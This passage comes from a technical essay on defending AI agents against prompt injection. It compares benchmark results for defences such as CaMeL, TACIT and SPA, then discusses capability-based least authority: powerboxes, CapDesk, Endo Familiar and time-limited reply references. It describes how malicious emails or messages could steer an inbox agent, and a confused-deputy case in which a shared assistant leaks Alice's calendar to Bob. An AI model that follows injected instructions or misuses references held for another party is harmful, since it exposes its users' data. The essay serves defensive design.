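| | Travel tasks finished | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| | Successful attacks, of 949 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | Banking tasks finished | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| | Workspace tasks finished | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| | Slack tasks finished | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| | Travel tasks finished | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| | Successful attacks, of 949 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

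With Gemini, TACIT finished more tasks than CaMeL in banking and travel, and CaMeL finished more in the other two domains. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL finished more in all four. TACIT trails by more than 28 points in the workspace domain, where the agent handles mail, calendars and files, although Odersky and colleagues describe its results as within a comparable range. TACIT's large lead in travel with Gemini is weak evidence about the two designs. CaMeL finished 74.3% of the same tasks with o4-mini-high, so something particular to Gemini probably went wrong.

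CaMeL's ban on functions therefore doesn't seem to have held it back on these tasks. Most of them need a few calls in the right order, which a program without functions can express.

SPA's figures show more directly how much strict label checks reduce task completion, because Girrens and Wang ran the same system with and without the checks. GPT-5.4 nano finished 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. With the checks on, about 53% of runs ended before the first step because the checker had rejected the plan. The checks prevented four attacks but reduced the number of finished tasks by almost half. The trade-off might have looked better with stronger attacks.

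Girrens and Wang also split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, in which the agent had to reuse earlier results. Here the checks lowered the share of finished tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Hiding the saved results from the planner lowered it much less, from 65.9% to 62.5% with the checks off. In the optional mode where the planner invents its own tools, SPA finished at most 14.1% of the original tasks, because it often failed to match the invented tools to real ones.

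### Planning before looking

Piet and colleagues estimated how many web tasks an agent could plan completely in advance. For each WebArena task, one of six annotators judged, without running an agent, whether someone could write the program from the user's request and a description of the site's functions. The group then reviewed the labels together.

By their count, 81% of the tasks can be done by a fully static program, which calls no model while it runs. The rest need a quarantined model for steps such as finding dissatisfied customers in a shop's reviews. No task required a new plan partway through. A static program was enough for 91% of the tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code, but for only 2 of the 23 on Wikipedia, where most answers are in the text of an article.

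Most sites don't offer the complete and trustworthy set of functions that all of this assumes. WebArena's discussion forum has 16 functions, which cover only a third of its 129 tasks. GitLab has hundreds, yet some tasks still require clicking through its pages. Piet and colleagues accept that this makes 81% an upper limit, and conclude that missing interfaces are the main obstacle.

That conclusion depends on the benchmark as well. The goals of WebArena's tasks are fully stated, so unsurprisingly none needs a new plan. Even if a suitable program exists, the agent has to write it without trying anything first. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user asks for "furnture" products. An agent that acts step by step gets no results, notices the spelling mistake and searches again. A fixed program searches for the misspelled word and stops, unless its author thought of this case. A project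 search for "COVID location tracker" fails in the same way if the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker".

Piet and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user about unclear requests before it starts, or include retries in the program. For tasks that are safe to repeat, it could also run several versions and keep the best result. They test none of these ideas, and they still prefer step-by-step agents for open exploration, sites that change often and work across many sites.

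### What nobody has measured

The tasks in these tests are short. The agent answers a customer, fixes one bug or does a small task in a mailbox, and SPA's longest sequences have five requests. In open-ended work that lasts for days, an agent often discovers halfway through that it needs a package or service nobody expected. This problem doesn't show up in a benchmark whose designers supply every function the tasks require. SWE-bench Lite is the closest of these tests to ordinary software work, and TACIT fell slightly behind on it.

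None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Better models will probably fail fewer tasks because of compiler errors, since they write better Scala. SPA's losses are harder to recover with a better model, because even a perfect planner can't pay an invoice if the rules forbid using the account number printed on it. A more capable planner might find more plans that satisfy the rules, but some tasks have no such plan unless the user or the developer relaxes the rules.

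## Least authority: who decides what the code receives

Someone has to decide what a program receives at the start and when to relax a rule later. A capability language only enforces these decisions. A guest program that receives the browser's whole `fetch` function can contact any server, even if it only needs to post to one notice board.

The argument for confining agents with capabilities has two premises:

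1. The agent's program can act on the world only through the references it holds.
2. Those references allow what the task needs and nothing more.

If the sandbox confines the code to the references it receives, and those references match the task, an attacker who deceives the agent can do no harm beyond what the task allows. Engineers can find and repair flaws in the sandbox. But no language can check whether the references match the task, because the check would require a full description of the task, and users usually give only a sentence.

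Schneier on Security (2026), the blog of security researcher Bruce Schneier, uses a request for coffee to show what such a sentence leaves out. A friend asked for coffee will pour a cup from the pot or buy one in a shop, but won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although nobody ruled these out. The post proposes a "Genie coefficient" to measure how far an AI system departs from such unspoken assumptions, and argues that more careful wording won't fix the problem. A list of permissions has the same weakness, since permission to pick up a cup also covers the stranger's cup.

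Finding an object can also take more authority than using it. To send Alice the notes from Monday's meeting, an agent needs one file and one address. But if the user doesn't say which file holds the notes, someone has to search the folder, and if the agent does it, it needs permission to read every file there.

Miller argues that no single party can limit every part of a computer system to the authority it needs, because that party would have to understand what every part does. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner knows enough to coordinate everyone's plans. For example, an administrator doesn't know which spreadsheet an employee will want to edit this afternoon, and the employee doesn't know what the spreadsheet program's math library needs. On this view, whoever knows a particular job should grant the authority for it.

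### Choosing a file as the grant

When someone opens a file on a desktop computer, the person who knows the job is the user. CapDesk, a desktop that Marc Stiegler and others built in E, treats the user's choice of a file as permission to use it. Opening a file in a text editor works like this:

1. The user clicks "Open", and the editor asks CapDesk for a file.
2. CapDesk, which holds all of the user's authority, shows its own file dialog.
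3. The user picks `budget.txt`.
4. CapDesk gives the editor a reference to that file and nothing else.

People in the field call this kind of trusted dialog a *powerbox*. On an ordinary desktop, the editor would get only the file's name, as `cp` does. CapDesk users do no extra work. Double-clicking a file or dragging it onto a program can also grant access.

Existing programs can also benefit from least authority. Stiegler's Polaris, for Windows XP, runs a program such as Excel in a separate user account that starts with little authority. When the user opens a spreadsheet, the account gains access to that file. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly left macros switched on because they no longer feared their documents. But Polaris can't divide authority inside Excel, so every macro and library in it can still change the open spreadsheet.

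Others tried to reduce the user's part further. *Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009) describes a file-sharing system that checks who may open each file and encrypts it in transit without the user seeing these steps. In *Fwd*, Miller (2010) passed on a message from Tyler Close about a powerbox for web browsers that let a page request permissions the user had received from other pages. Close wanted something lighter than CapDesk's pop-up window.

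Miller estimates the benefit with a grid that has a row for each program and a column for each thing it might damage. The height of a row is the chance that an attacker corrupts the program, and the width of a column is the damage the attacker could do there. The filled cells mark what each program can reach, and their total area represents the risk:

```
risk = sum over filled cells of (chance of corruption x damage)
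```

Suppose a user has files worth $10,000 and runs ten programs, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year. If every program can reach every file, the expected loss for the year is 10 × 1% × $10,000, or $1,000. If each program can reach only one file worth $10, the expected loss is $1. CapDesk, which grants the programs access, can still reach everything, so even a 0.1% chance of corruption there adds $10. These numbers are invented, and Miller concedes that the real ones are largely unobtainable, but they illustrate how most of the remaining risk can end up in the program that grants access.

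CapDesk also doesn't restrict programs that the user starts outside it. Users grant some kinds of access without choosing a file. An email program needs access to a mail server every day, so in Miller's design the user grants it once, in the settings.

### The DarpaBrowser review

The DarpaBrowser was a web browser written in E to test these ideas. It ran under CapDesk and could use a plug-in that might be malicious to draw web pages. The plug-in didn't need the network access that the browser did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a security review by David Wagner and Dean Tribble of the browser, CapDesk and E itself.

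According to Miller, the 2002 review reported many vulnerabilities, including the mistakes in E's list of approved Java methods. Those mistakes affect the choice of what to grant as well as the enforcement of grants. A programmer who gave a plug-in a tamed Java object could have given it more power than the list suggested, and a user who did everything right in the dialog might not have known.

Miller describes the DarpaBrowser as a proof of concept, not yet a practical browser. The project therefore provides little evidence of how people would manage with powerboxes in daily use.

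### Tasks that don't name their objects

A powerbox works well when the user knows which object the program needs, as shell users often do. In `cat < foo.txt`, the user names the file. For `rm *.log`, the shell lists the matching files before it starts `rm`, so in principle it could pass references to those files alone. But `grep -r invoice .` searches a whole directory, and a script may read the names of its files from another file. In these cases, the user can at best choose a directory. An agent that receives an ordinary shell can access everything the shell can reach.

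A build tool, which turns source code into a finished program, needs the project's directory, a compiler and often packages from the internet. The project's developers choose these packages, which the user may never have heard of. The host could split the work into a download step with network access but no secrets, and a build step with the source code but no network access. This would stop the build step from sending the source code anywhere, but a malicious package could still alter the finished program.

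Now suppose a user tells an agent to "sort out my inbox". The agent can't know what it will need until it has read the messages, and strangers wrote many of them. Even without an AI model, Miller found the email client to be the worst case among the programs ordinary people use, because it needs such a dangerous combination of powers. For the agent, a careful developer might supply these references:

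| What the agent may need to do | A narrow reference for it | What a malicious message might still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| File a message | Change labels, but not delete | Hide an important message |
| Answer a message | Reply to its sender only | Get text from other messages in the reply |
| Pass a message on | Send to addresses in the user's contacts | Send it to the wrong contact |
| Accept an invitation | Add events to one calendar | Fill the calendar with false appointments |
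| Leave a mailing list | Open the link in the message | Make the agent visit an address the attacker chose |

Each reference is much narrower than full access to the mailbox, but together they still let an attacker do a fair amount of damage. They also settle questions the user never considered. For example, some people would expect a sorted inbox to have fewer messages in it, but this agent can't delete any.

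Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar conflict when they tested web browsers with built-in AI agents. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in their test and also the most limited. There is no clear way yet to solve the problems they found without giving up features. One browser is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is consistent with the inbox example.

### Granting at the start, asking, or proposing

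The simplest policy is to grant everything in the table at the start. The user makes one decision, and the agent can work overnight without interruption. But the agent holds every reference for the whole task, so a message that only needs filing could also lead it to send a reply or create a calendar entry. If the user reuses the same grant for a smaller job, such as counting unread messages, nearly all of those references will be unnecessary.

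Asking the user at each step keeps the authority granted closer to what the code needs. Cloudflare's assistant, for example, asks before it changes anything. But people who face too many requests stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. An agent sorting 200 messages might ask for 60 approvals. If one request is malicious and the user reads only one in ten, there is a 90% chance that the user will approve it unread.

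npm's `approve --all` command and developers' habit of regenerating LavaMoat policies suggest that people look for ways around such requests. Neither shows how many people read what they approve, and an approval that comes up once a month probably gets more attention than one that comes up every minute.

An approval request also differs from a powerbox, although both show the user a window. A powerbox has the user pick the object, which requires some idea of what the job is, whereas an approval request lets the user agree, without thinking about the job, to an object the agent has already picked, perhaps because a malicious message told it to. A developer can sometimes turn an approval request into a powerbox. Instead of asking "Send the report to j.smith@example.com?", the agent could ask "Who should get the report?" and let the user choose from the contacts. This takes a little longer,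 but it stops an attacker from choosing the recipient.

The last option is to have software propose the grant. LavaMoat does this for packages by generating policies that list what the code uses. Such a list is less reassuring for code that an agent has just written. If an injected message made the model write a line that forwards invoices, an analysis of the program will correctly list sending mail as something the program needs, and the proposed grant will allow it.

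A model could instead propose the grant from the user's request before it reads any outside text. An attacker's message couldn't influence that proposal, but without seeing the inbox, the model would probably propose too much or too little authority. Reading the messages first would allow a precise proposal, but would also let the senders influence it. A reasonable compromise is to fix an outer limit from the request alone, let the model choose within it, and ask the user only when a task needs to exceed it. That would reduce the number of questions, though someone still has to set the limit well.

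### Endo Familiar

In Endo Familiar, a demonstration from April 2026, an agent starts with one capability, rather than access to a full mailbox, and receives others only when someone explicitly grants them. The agent can't do useful work without the right capabilities, so whoever assigns the work has to think about which ones it needs.

Kowal's *Create Endo AI Agent Capp* proposes an agent that would run in the background with no interface of its own. It could exchange messages with the user, request capabilities, and save those it received under names it chose. It would also have to request the web address and credential for the language model it uses. When the model wrote code, the software would show the user a request to run it.

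Endo Familiar is a working demonstration that an agent can start with almost no authority and gain it one reference at a time. It doesn't measure how many handovers a normal day's work takes, how often people grant something they should refuse, or how many tasks the agent finishes compared with one that has broad access. Kowal plans to show users the code, but many can't read JavaScript, and those who can may tire of reading it.

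Saved capabilities also accumulate. An agent that received a folder in April, a calendar in May and a mailbox in June still holds all three in July unless someone revokes them. Each grant may have been appropriate at the time, but the agent now has the same access as one that received all three at the start, and the user may have forgotten how it got them.

### The model as a confused deputy

Careful grants don't settle which reference the model will use for whom. Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant that arranges their meetings, and it properly holds references to both calendars. Bob writes, "Before you book Friday, tell me what Alice is doing that day." The model might write this:

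```
bob.send(aliceCalendar.read("Friday"))
```

Both references are genuine, and the program needs both for its ordinary work, so a capability-safe language will run the line. But Alice let the assistant read her calendar to find free times, and the assistant has used that permission to tell Bob about her appointments.

With capabilities, Tymshare's customer would have had to supply a reference to the billing file instead of its name. Bob's sentence is like that file name, because he supplies only words and the model matches those words to its own references.

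Programmers avoid this mistake by keeping each reference tied to the purpose it came with, for instance in a separate variable. The line above also uses separate, well-named variables, but the model that chose between them received Alice's instructions, Bob's message and perhaps a stranger's invitation as one continuous text. The model may distinguish who wrote what, and better models presumably do so more often, but nothing in the language requires it to choose variables accordingly.

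One remedy is to give each party its own agent. Alice's agent holds her calendar, and Bob's agent holds his. Bob's agent also gets an object that answers only yes or no when asked whether Alice is free at a given time. His agent has no reference that leads to her appointments, however Bob phrases his request. It can still learn her free hours by asking about each hour in turn.

This is harder with an inbox, where every sender is a separate party. The host could start a fresh agent for each message and let it see nothing else. A malicious message could then affect only its own handling. But the agent couldn't notice that two invitations clash or that an invoice has already been paid. For that, some part of the system has to combine information from several senders, and if that part is a model reading their text, a malicious message could again affect how the others are handled.

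The references themselves can also be narrower and shorter-lived. This function, for a Hardened JavaScript host, lets a guest send one reply to one message within a limited time:

```
1   function lendReply(message, minutes) {
2       let target = message;
3       setTimeout(() => { target = null; }, minutes * 60000);
4       return harden({
5           reply(text) {
6               if (target === null) throw Error('No longer valid');
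7               const m = target;
8               target = null;
9               m.reply(String(text));
10          }
11      });
12  }
```

The variable `target` works as it does in Redell's caretaker. Line 3 clears it when the time runs out, and line 8 clears it after the first use. Line 8 has to come before line 9 because converting the guest's `text` to a string can run the guest's own code, and that code might call `reply` a second time. The guest can't choose the recipient, since the host's `m.reply` sends only to the author of the message.

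An agent limited to one reply can still include text from any message it has read, but if it has read only the message it is answering, it has no other mail to reveal. Limiting both what the agent reads and what it sends therefore works much better than limiting either alone. Even with both limits, the reply could still commit the user to something, such as a price or a date, because an agent with permission to reply can agree to what the sender proposes.

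Expiry helps most with the grants that would otherwise pile up between April and July. It does nothing against a bad message that arrives in the first minute. The right length is also hard to choose. If a grant lasts ten minutes and the work takes three hours, the user has to renew it 17 times and will probably start approving the renewals without reading them.
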